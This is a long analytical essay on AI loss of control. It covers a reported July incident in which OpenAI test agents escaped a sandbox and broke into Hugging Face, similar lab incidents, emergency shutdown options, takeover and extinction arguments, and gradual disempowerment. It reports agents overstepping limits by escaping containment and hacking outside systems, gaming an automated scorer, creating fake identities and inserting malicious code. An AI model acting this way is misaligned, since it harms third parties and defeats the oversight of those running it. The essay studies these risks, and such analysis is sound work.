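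McKerchar writes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the earliest of the three break-ins happened in April. The AI agents Anthropic used for its search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR. The models' instructions had described a simulation, and Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

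In a separate test, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and recorded 19 actions it had not approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

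CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These cases seem to have involved far fewer agents than the 700 that attacked Hugging Face, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

### Was it ordinary negligence?

Alberto offers two explanations for the year's incidents, that the technology is uncontrollable or that the industry is negligent, and says his point about slowing down holds either way. But which explanation is right matters a great deal for how far people can control AI, because companies already know how to correct much ordinary negligence.

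The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that the break-in resulted from negligence. It says the AI systems were still under the control of their handlers, who had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. It quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a longtime observer of AI, who blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions" and objects to describing the agents as a scheming swarm.

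Many security specialists would agree about the remedy. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends old precautions, such as isolating any system that runs code and limiting what each account can do. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, sees the OpenAI case mainly as a failure of containment.

Much of the record supports them. Staff could have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI restarted it on 7 July without understanding what the agents had been doing. It also had not applied its existing monitoring of agents' reasoning to all such tests. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that agents with the instructions and set-up of its products were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

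A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but even a small risk per agent adds up across a very large number of agents. The formula for spot checks on missiles applies here too. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents in a test, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out. The chance of at least one escape is about 86%. If each agent's chance falls to 1 in a million, the chance of at least one escape drops to 2%, but over 50 such tests it rises to 63%. One escape can lead to more, because an agent that finds a way out can share it with others, as the agents did in July.

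The column is wrong about two important facts. OpenAI had disabled safeguards against hacking so that it could measure the models' skill, but it had left the sandbox and the limits on internet access in place. The agents got past these through previously unknown software flaws. The column says instead that OpenAI disabled the guardrails that would have prevented the hack, to see what would happen. The agents were also not under their handlers' control in any useful sense, since OpenAI took nine days to learn that they had entered Hugging Face.

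Poor security also doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during training, partly because training sometimes rewarded it by mistake. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. A better sandbox would hold such agents for longer, but they would still try to cheat. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. People also caused the bad training, but they know much less about correcting it than about securing a network.

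### Or is control failing?

In his September essay, Amodei argues against dismissing the break-in as one company's failure. He grants that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about what more capable agents would do. He runs Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so he has an interest in OpenAI's embarrassment, but he counts Anthropic's own incidents as part of the same problem.

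Probably no one was better placed to control these agents than OpenAI, which had built the models, owned the computers, could read the agents' written reasoning and could stop a test without anyone's permission. If control failed there, it could fail more easily at a company that has less money or only rents the model. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones. She was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

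Her estimate seems too high for what happened in July. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the automated scorer but little evidence that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers. That is only mildly reassuring, because for most of the time no human was watching closely enough for the agents to need to deceive them. But when people finally intervened in force, they quickly removed the agents' access. OpenAI mostly failed to use the control it had. The exception was the repair of 5 and 6 July, when its staff tried to shut the agents in but the agents got out again.

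The other companies' incidents support Amodei's warning more strongly than the July break-in does alone. Anthropic left its test environment open to the internet by mistake, which is ordinary negligence, and nobody noticed one of the resulting break-ins for months. The companies also already had notice of such problems, because in May METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from sandboxes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all supplied information for the report.

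Negligence that people could correct can therefore persist, as it did in Groningen, when correcting it is expensive or slow. Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law. He compares the case with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted the student under the same law. One likely difference is that the student meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. If the law depends on that intention, it gives AI companies little reason to watch their agents more closely.

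## Whether an AI system outside its developer's reach could be stopped

OpenAI could end the July break-in because its agents ran on its own computers. When a model runs on somebody else's computers, its developer has no direct way to shut it down. A model can end up there because its developer published it or because it is acting against the people responsible for it. Developers have published many thousands of models. Nobody has yet reported an AI system that stayed out of human control for long, so the evidence on how to stop one comes from exercises, analogies and arguments.

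### Why nobody can recall a published model

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A developer that publishes the file can't later delete the copies other people have downloaded. Meta had this problem in early 2023, when it shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers and somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept using the copies they had.

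A company that runs its own model can screen requests, ban abusive users and withdraw the model altogether. It loses these controls over any copy of the model's weights that someone else runs. The copy still has the safeguards the developer trained into it, such as refusing to help with weapons. But anyone who holds the weights can train them further, and removing those safeguards costs far less than making the model did.

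Developers can do more before release. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that leaving dangerous biology out of the training data resisted later tampering much better than teaching a finished model to refuse. But a user can still supply the missing knowledge, and the method is harder to apply to hacking because a model that writes software well has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

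In late 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. If that gap persists, at some point in 2027 anyone may be able to download a model as good at hacking as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The gap gives software makers time to find and repair flaws using the closed models while only a few companies have a dangerous new ability.

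The Chinese government could restrict the supply of new open models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. The exemption is sensible, since no law can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Licensing would let officials block a new model before its release. But the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, so it probably doesn't plan to refuse many licences.

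### The case for publishing models anyway

In July 2026 a group of companies argued for open models in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft led the effort and that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. They argued that keeping a model closed doesn't by itself make it safe, because attackers can breach it, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also said that if everybody relies on a few closed models, a fault in one affects many people at once, and that independent researchers can look for weaknesses in an open model and develop safeguards.

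The break-in that month was a good example for the signatories, because Hugging Face's staff had to use an open-weight model when closed ones refused to help. Companies with closed models can meet part of this need by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, but this only helps defenders who were vetted before the attack began.

Anthropic did not sign. According to Willison, Amodei replied three days later that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but added that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. Both sides have commercial interests at stake. Nvidia and Amazon supply the chips and computing power that open models run on, while Anthropic competes with models that are free to download.

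The argument that openness helps defenders is stronger for hacking than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it for every user within days, but there is no comparable fix for the human body, and even a fast vaccine takes months. A reasonable policy might therefore let developers publish models that are good at finding software flaws once defenders have had a head start, but be much stricter about models that could help someone make a pathogen.

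### How a published model differs from an escaped virus

A virus can copy itself using what is already inside the people it infects, but an AI system's weights do nothing on a disk until someone runs them. In this way, stored weights are like the frozen influenza samples that probably started the 1977 pandemic.

Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the model needs

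1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

of memory. A typical laptop has about 16 GB. An advanced AI chip has somewhere around 200 GB, so the model needs at least five of them, along with the electricity to run and cool them. Most people who want to run such a model have to rent the hardware from a cloud company, which can check who its customers are and cut them off.

People can still interrupt some misuse of a published model, but only one user at a time. Cloud companies would have trouble telling a criminal from the many customers who run the same model for ordinary work. The need for powerful hardware also becomes a weaker safeguard each year, because developers keep fitting the same abilities into smaller models.

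An AI model would be much more like a virus if it could obtain computers, pay for them and start new copies without anyone's help. Stopping it would then mean finding and shutting down every copy, or cutting off the machines and power they all depend on.

### Would anyone notice in time?

RAND, an American research institute, published several studies in 2025 on how governments might respond to a loss of control over AI. One of these, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and companies had not agreed on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Detection relied mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Open models are even harder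 to monitor, because people can alter and run them without anyone knowing.

Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. If AI companies had agreed on one, as astronomers have for asteroids, OpenAI's staff might have had to stop their test after the 27 June alarm.

The new state laws and outside evaluators have improved some of this since 2025. But under New York's 72-hour deadline, a report on the July intrusion could have arrived after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Reports that can take three days are more useful for helping governments learn from an incident than for stopping it.

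Even after people notice an attack, they may not know what is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible. Hugging Face also did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. Such uncertainty is more dangerous for a government than for a company, because a government that mistook a runaway system's attack for one by a nuclear-armed rival could start a war.

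### Containment and the harm it would do

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2026), a researcher at Wichita State University, discusses responding to an incident after it has been detected. He considers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He builds on a classification that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) drew up for policymakers in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, mainly by matching kinds of incident with kinds of response.

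He recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow. American stock exchanges already use them. If the main share index falls by 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes so that people can work out what is happening. Such pauses cause little disruption, and they work because a market fall isn't a deliberate attempt to get round them.

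An AI system working against its operators might try to evade their control. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, with higher officials authorising each step. Responders would keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone, since relaxing it too early would force them to start again.

The lowest of his three classes covers anything up to the shutdown of a single data centre. OpenAI's response in July would belong there. In the middle class, governments would shut down groups of data centres, disconnect parts of the internet or disable robots. He expects this would severely damage supply chains if it lasted for days. In the highest class, governments would cut off electricity and industrial production, which would interrupt food, water and medical care, probably for billions of people.

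He suggests that governments should take a measure only when the harm from the incident is about as large as the harm the measure would do. In practice they would also have to allow for doubt. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *L* the number of deaths it would cause if nobody stopped it, *C* the number of deaths a shutdown would cause, and *e* the chance that the shutdown would work. A shutdown saves lives on average if

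*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose the AI system would kill 100 million people, and a blackout ordered to stop it would kill 1 million and work half the time. Leaders should order the blackout if they think there is more than a 2% chance that the threat is real. If stored food and backup power had cut the deaths from the blackout to 100,000, the threshold would be 0.2%. Preparing for a blackout therefore makes it easier to order one in time, which is why Gruetzemacher strongly emphasizes preparation.

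For the same reason, he mostly opposes automatic triggers for the most severe measures. A detector that raised a false alarm on only one day in 10,000 would black out a country about once every 27 years. The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 did no lasting harm because officers had time to check them before anyone acted.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and hopes a response could still work when they are poor. That may be right for the mild measures, but he also says cutting off the power would require extremely high confidence, which he doubts anyone could get quickly. In a fast-moving crisis, leaders might have to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late, and his framework doesn't settle which is worse.

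### Last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND physical scientist Michael Vermeer examined three measures that one country could take quickly on its own: shutting down the global internet, setting off a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, and releasing a specialised AI to fight the rogue one.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks in nearly every country, so shutting it down completely would require many companies and governments to cooperate. A single government has more power to cut off the internet within its own country. Egypt cut off nearly all of its internet traffic during the protests of January 2011, but it had only a few large providers to deal with.

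A nuclear explosion at high altitude sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. When the United States tested one over the Pacific in 1962, streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. Nobody knows how much of a modern power grid would survive several such explosions. They would also damage hospitals and water pumps along with the data centres.

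A specialised AI would do the least physical harm, but Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need to be about as free to act as the system it was meant to stop. Whoever released it would then have two systems to control. He thinks it would be more useful for cleaning up after other measures have contained the threat.

In the Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI*, Keating (2026) reports that Vermeer found mixed chances of success for the three measures and a serious risk of collateral damage. The leading models already run in many data centres at once, so unplugging one computer wouldn't stop them. AI companies have begun to build their own ways to stop a system in an emergency, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

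### Preparing for AI as for a natural disaster

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics as emergencies that call for monitoring and prevention, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This gives officials a reason to write a working plan for AI incidents, though the listing is not itself such a plan.

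Much of the planning would be the same as for earthquakes, because after any disaster people need food, water, medicine and electricity, and need to know who is in charge. Gruetzemacher points out that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but no government has acted on their work. He also suggests that power stations should keep a physical way to shut down quickly that nobody can block through a computer.

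These measures are also easier to agree on than a slowdown. A town can buy backup generators without falling behind anyone, and they will be useful in a storm even if no AI ever escapes. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly for such preparation because damaging AI incidents may become permanent.

But stopping an AI system could mean causing a second disaster, which rescuers rarely have to do after an earthquake. The nearest everyday parallel is probably in California, where electricity companies turn off the power in dry, windy weather so that their lines can't start wildfires. In October 2019, these shutoffs left more than two million people without power, including some who relied on medical equipment at home. Many were furious, and some doubted that the shutoffs were necessary. A government that cut off a whole country because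 of an AI system nobody could see would face the same doubts on a far larger scale.

Cooperation between countries would also matter more than it does after an earthquake, because copies of a system could be running in several countries. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, recommends protocols that international organisations could activate without waiting for governments to agree. The Financial Stability Board, for example, already coordinates responses to financial crises and could extend its arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Such protocols would save time, but no such body can order a government to switch off its data centres.

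*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* takes up a more hopeful idea from RAND, that engineers could design safeguards to protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. It points out that these defences would work whether the attacker was a runaway AI system, a hostile state or a criminal with an open model. If they were good enough, publishing model weights would no longer endanger human survival. But they would have to cover a huge number of old and badly maintained systems, and thousands of owners would have to pay for them.

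*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) also found limited optimism among experts about legal and policy measures. For the study, 24 American specialists assessed 11 categories of measures over three rounds in early 2025, before the break-ins made the danger more concrete.

### Will there be many chances to intervene?

Many sceptics think such emergency plans are unnecessary because people would have stopped the system long before. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument and put it together from several writers' remarks. In outline, it runs:

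1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, people would have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decision at one of them.

The checkpoints include the decision to build the system, which is where Pinker would stop. For a catastrophe to follow, people would also have to give up control of the energy and chips the system needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to turn it off. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that until the economy is fully automated, a superintelligence would need people as much as people need the plants that produce oxygen, so it would have reason to keep people alive. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice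 this happening?" By 2023 he had changed his mind and called AI an existential risk, though he was mainly worried about misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection. By definition, a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it might not need anyone to hand it money or weapons. Turning it off might also do great damage if people had come to rely on it.

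This is a fair reply to Schmidt's question, but much of its force comes from defining the AI as better than people at nearly everything, which includes getting past checkpoints. Real systems may spend years being very good at hacking but poor at running a chip factory, and the checkpoints could work during that time. Some limits also don't depend on intelligence. Gruetzemacher draws on RAND research which argues that people needn't outsmart a superintelligence if they build defences on physical and mathematical constraints that it can't escape.

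Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, but they doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system before building it. The abilities of new models have often surprised their developers. People would also have to cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised that proposal, but nobody disputes that the laboratories did not join.

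The weakest step in the argument is assuming that people will use an opportunity to stop a system because they have one. OpenAI's staff let one checkpoint go by on 27 June, although they would have lost very little by stopping the test. If people can miss such an easy chance, having many chances is less reassuring than it looks, especially when the same mistake could spoil several of them.

### Four layers of safety

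Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to put numbers on this. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive only if one premise turns out to be false, and each can be false in two main ways. This gives four layers of safety:

- Technical plateau: building extremely powerful AI proves too difficult.
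- Cultural plateau: humanity bans it.
- Alignment: people build such AI, but its goals give it no reason to destroy them.
- Oversight: some systems do have that goal, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Safety engineers call this a Swiss cheese model, because an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier layers have already failed. If each fails half the time, the answer is

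0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6%. If each fails 90% of the time, it is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, or about 66%. The table gives several of their examples, with the chance that each layer works.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
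| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **All four fail** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **65.6%** |

The optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine for each layer, but by a factor of more than 6,000 for the total risk. The model therefore doesn't establish how large the risk is, but it does show how confident an optimist has to be. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance, and wants to keep the total risk below 5%, has to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work.

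The 6% figure is easy to misread. It is correct if the layers fail independently, like four tosses of a coin. But suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the hard world, companies and countries are racing one another and each layer fails 80% of the time. In the easy world, they cooperate and each layer fails 20% of the time. Any single layer still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is

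0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.205 + 0.001 ≈ 21%.

A shared cause of failure has more than tripled the risk, although no layer has become less reliable on average, because each failure is evidence of being in the hard world. Once the first layer has failed, the chance that the second fails rises from 50% to 68%. If the second fails too, the third has a 76% chance of failing, and if the third also fails, the fourth has a 79% chance. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by asking how likely each layer is to fail after the earlier ones have. But a reader who puts 50% in every row without considering shared causes will underestimate the risk.

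A race is one such cause, because it makes a ban harder to agree on and leaves less time for alignment and monitoring. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI systems will be harder to align and oversee if they are competing with people for resources or control.

One layer's failure can also strengthen another. They argue that an accident might persuade people to ban more powerful AI, as the Hindenburg disaster ended travel by airship. On this view, safety work that prevents small accidents could do harm by removing these warnings. They think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no simple change to the system would have prevented it. AI clearly caused the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody was hurt, many observers thought better sandboxes would have prevented it, and no ban followed.

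Cappelen and colleagues are most doubtful about oversight, because it would have to work for a very long time. If the risk of a fatal failure is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require cutting the yearly risk to about 0.01%.

But this calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every ten years, the total over all future time would be about 2%. The disagreement is about whether safety work will keep reducing the risk. Cappelen and colleagues expect it to fall behind at times, as AI systems gain abilities that existing safeguards weren't built for. The agents' escape in July was a small example, and OpenAI's new monitoring is an attempt to catch up.

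### Could an AI system kill everyone?

The model may be missing a fifth layer, since even a powerful and hostile AI might fail to wipe people out. Vermeer studied this question at RAND with an engineer and a mathematician. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out for AI to be a conclusive extinction threat in any scenario, and then tried to disprove it.

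They concluded that launching every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But they could not rule out extinction from a combination of engineered diseases, or from the deliberate release of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide.

Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. The Los Angeles Times column that blamed the July break-in on negligence goes further, reporting that all the threats he studied require human action. But in Vermeer's account, the people who helped might not know what they were helping with.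 He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

The column quotes his more recent view that forecasts of extinction are better seen as "prophecies", since they rest on assumptions nobody can test. That is a reasonable objection to precise percentages, including those in the table above, and also to confident predictions that people will survive.

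The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI which had taken control would have no reason to hurry. It could try one method after another, or use its power over some people against the rest. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND concedes in its report that a capable adversary might combine several methods. An obstacle that would stop any single plan may not stop an opponent that can change its plan, as OpenAI's agents did when they found a new way out of a repaired system.

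The reply is strong, but it only applies after people have permanently lost control. Vermeer's four requirements matter most before then, because governments can use them to decide what to guard. If an AI can't get access to weapons or factories, it can't use them, however long it waits.

Extinction is also a very high threshold for judging that a risk is out of control. A nuclear war that starved five billion people would not cause extinction. Cappelen and colleagues' estimates also cover outcomes in which most people die, or in which the survivors can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, so the difficulty of killing everyone would lower those estimates only a little.

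Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better surveillance for new diseases. The last three measures would protect people from a reckless government or a terrorist as well as from an AI system, and they don't require anyone to find the system or switch it off.

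## Growing dependence on AI as a loss of control without a single event

Some researchers worry that people could lose control of AI gradually, by handing over one task after another until they could no longer take the tasks back. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this kind of danger systemic because it doesn't require any single AI system to behave badly. Emergency plans are useful only if somebody notices an emergency, and in this case there would be no break-in to investigate and no obvious moment to use LeCun's off switch.

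### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of the argument. In outline, it runs:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
2. As AI does more of that work, they will need people less.
3. Each company, government or person who replaces human work with AI has a good reason to do so.
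4. As the need for people falls, so does people's influence, and economies, states and cultures drift away from what people want.
5. Losing influence in one area weakens people in the others, so the influence is hard to regain.
6. So humanity could permanently lose control of its future without anyone planning it.

Farmers, shippers and cafés supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

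People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose workers receive 60% of all income, and then the economy grows twentyfold while their pay only doubles. Their share falls to

60% × 2 / 20 = 6%.

People could buy twice as much as before, but companies would mostly serve other customers. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

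States need their citizens too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that revenue from AI would have the same effect. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but its government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and army. Human soldiers can also refuse orders, while an army of obedient machines would not. Soviet special forces refused in August 1991, when coup leaders wanted them to storm the Russian parliament.

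The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, so an ideology that destroyed its community usually died out too. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideas no matter how much people suffered from them.

If governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it protects people from one system by making them more dependent on another. Lost influence would be hard to regain, partly because the state would need citizens less. People have resisted bad employers and governments by striking, shopping elsewhere or refusing to obey, but these methods work only while someone needs their cooperation.

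Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people who are losing influence to argue, organise and resist, with serious social conflict along the way. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike is some evidence for this. It lasted nearly five months and won limits on how studios may use AI. But the writers won because the studios still needed them, so this kind of resistance has to come before workers can be replaced.

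Estimates of the danger vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. One of the 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), citing gradual disempowerment as one reason, put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% on current trends and 5% with pragmatic precautions. Like Ord's 1 in 6, these estimates are personal judgements.

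### A company that hands its decisions to AI

Sensible decisions can add up to dependence, as the example of a hypothetical freight company shows. It employs 100 planners, who decide which lorry carries what and at what price. They cost $80,000 each, or $8 million in total, a year, and an AI system would do the job for $2 million a year. The company makes a profit of $5 million a year and does not want to dismiss anyone.

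Then its rivals switch to AI, and each uses the $6 million a year it saves to cut its prices. If the company matches those prices and keeps its planners, it loses $1 million a year. So it switches too, and its profit returns to $5 million. Customers pay less, but none of the companies earns more than before.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes how a company could stop checking an AI's decisions. At first, a few people check them, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money.

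Now suppose the company wants its planners back. Each year, it loses a quarter of the former planners who can still do the job, because they retire, settle into other work or lose the skill. After *t* years, 100 × 0.75^*t* of them are left. A new planner needs a year of training on full pay, and an experienced one can train two people at a time.

| | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
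| Former planners who can still do the job | 75 | 6 |
| New planners to train | 25 | 94 |
| Cost of training | $2 million | $7.5 million |
| Time to rebuild the team | 1 year | 3 years |
| Extra running cost compared with AI | $6 million a year | $6 million a year |

A company that switched back alone could shorten the delay by hiring planners from a rival, unless its rivals had dismissed theirs too. The larger obstacle is the disadvantage of $6 million a year, which stays the same over time and lasts as long as rivals keep using AI. A law that made every company switch back would remove that disadvantage but would not restore the planners' skills, so the whole industry would still need about three years to rebuild.

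The company depends on AI but has not yet lost control, because it can still go back if it pays enough. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people would be permanently disempowered only if they had lost their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how losing influence could lead to losing the means of restoring it. People who no longer make decisions lose the ability to judge them, and then they can't effectively challenge them. A freight company is unlikely to lose control this way, but a government might if its officials had forgotten how to run the tax system or the army without AI.

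### Do AI systems evolve as organisms do?

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, argues that the same competition would also change the AI systems. Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI meets all three conditions, because developers make many different systems, build new ones from old ones, and imitate whatever sells.

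He expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, regardless of intent. For example, an AI system whose instructions are "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it may earn its owner more money. He also counts many AI systems that take people's jobs as selfish, and a tractor might qualify under the same definition. Defining the term this broadly makes his conclusion easier to accept but less frightening than it sounds.

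Even a small advantage matters if there are enough generations. Suppose 1% of AI systems are careless, and careless systems spread 10% faster in each generation than careful ones. The ratio of careless to careful systems starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, so the two are equally common after *n* generations, where

1.1^*n* = 99, which gives *n* ≈ 48.

With a new generation every two months, that would take eight years. If buyers or regulators instead made careless systems spread more slowly than careful ones, the careless ones would become steadily rarer.

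The comparison with evolution is weakest here, because people influence which AI systems spread. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that, at least at first, people will decide which systems get computing power and therefore which ones have successors. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals evolved a drive to dominate because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI for being useful. On this view, selection makes AI submissive, to the point of flattering its users.

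Hendrycks anticipated the objection and replied that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices amount to natural selection. The freight company did choose this way. But his reply shows only that companies will favour AI that makes them money, and a profitable AI system can also be obedient.

People set the conditions under which both dogs and drug-resistant bacteria evolved. Breeders got tame dogs because they could see which ones were aggressive and not breed them. Nobody wanted resistant bacteria, but each course of antibiotics kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. AI developers can select against a bad trait, as breeders did, when they can see it and can afford to reject it. If the trait is hidden or profitable, it can spread the way resistance does. The cheating that OpenAI's training rewarded by mistake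 is closer to resistance than to tameness.

People's influence over selection might also fade. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) calculates that the alignment seen shortly after AI decouples from humans may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains. Good behaviour in the early years would then be weak evidence of good behaviour later. Hendrycks thinks companies and countries could remove much of the pressure by cooperating, which the race model also suggests.

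Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on his argument. The freight planners would lose their jobs to a perfectly obedient AI system too.

### How much work people have handed over

AI companies have gone furthest in handing work to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different figures. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put the share at over 90% for September and said its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

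Claude has also taken over some of the research. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. In another internal test, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

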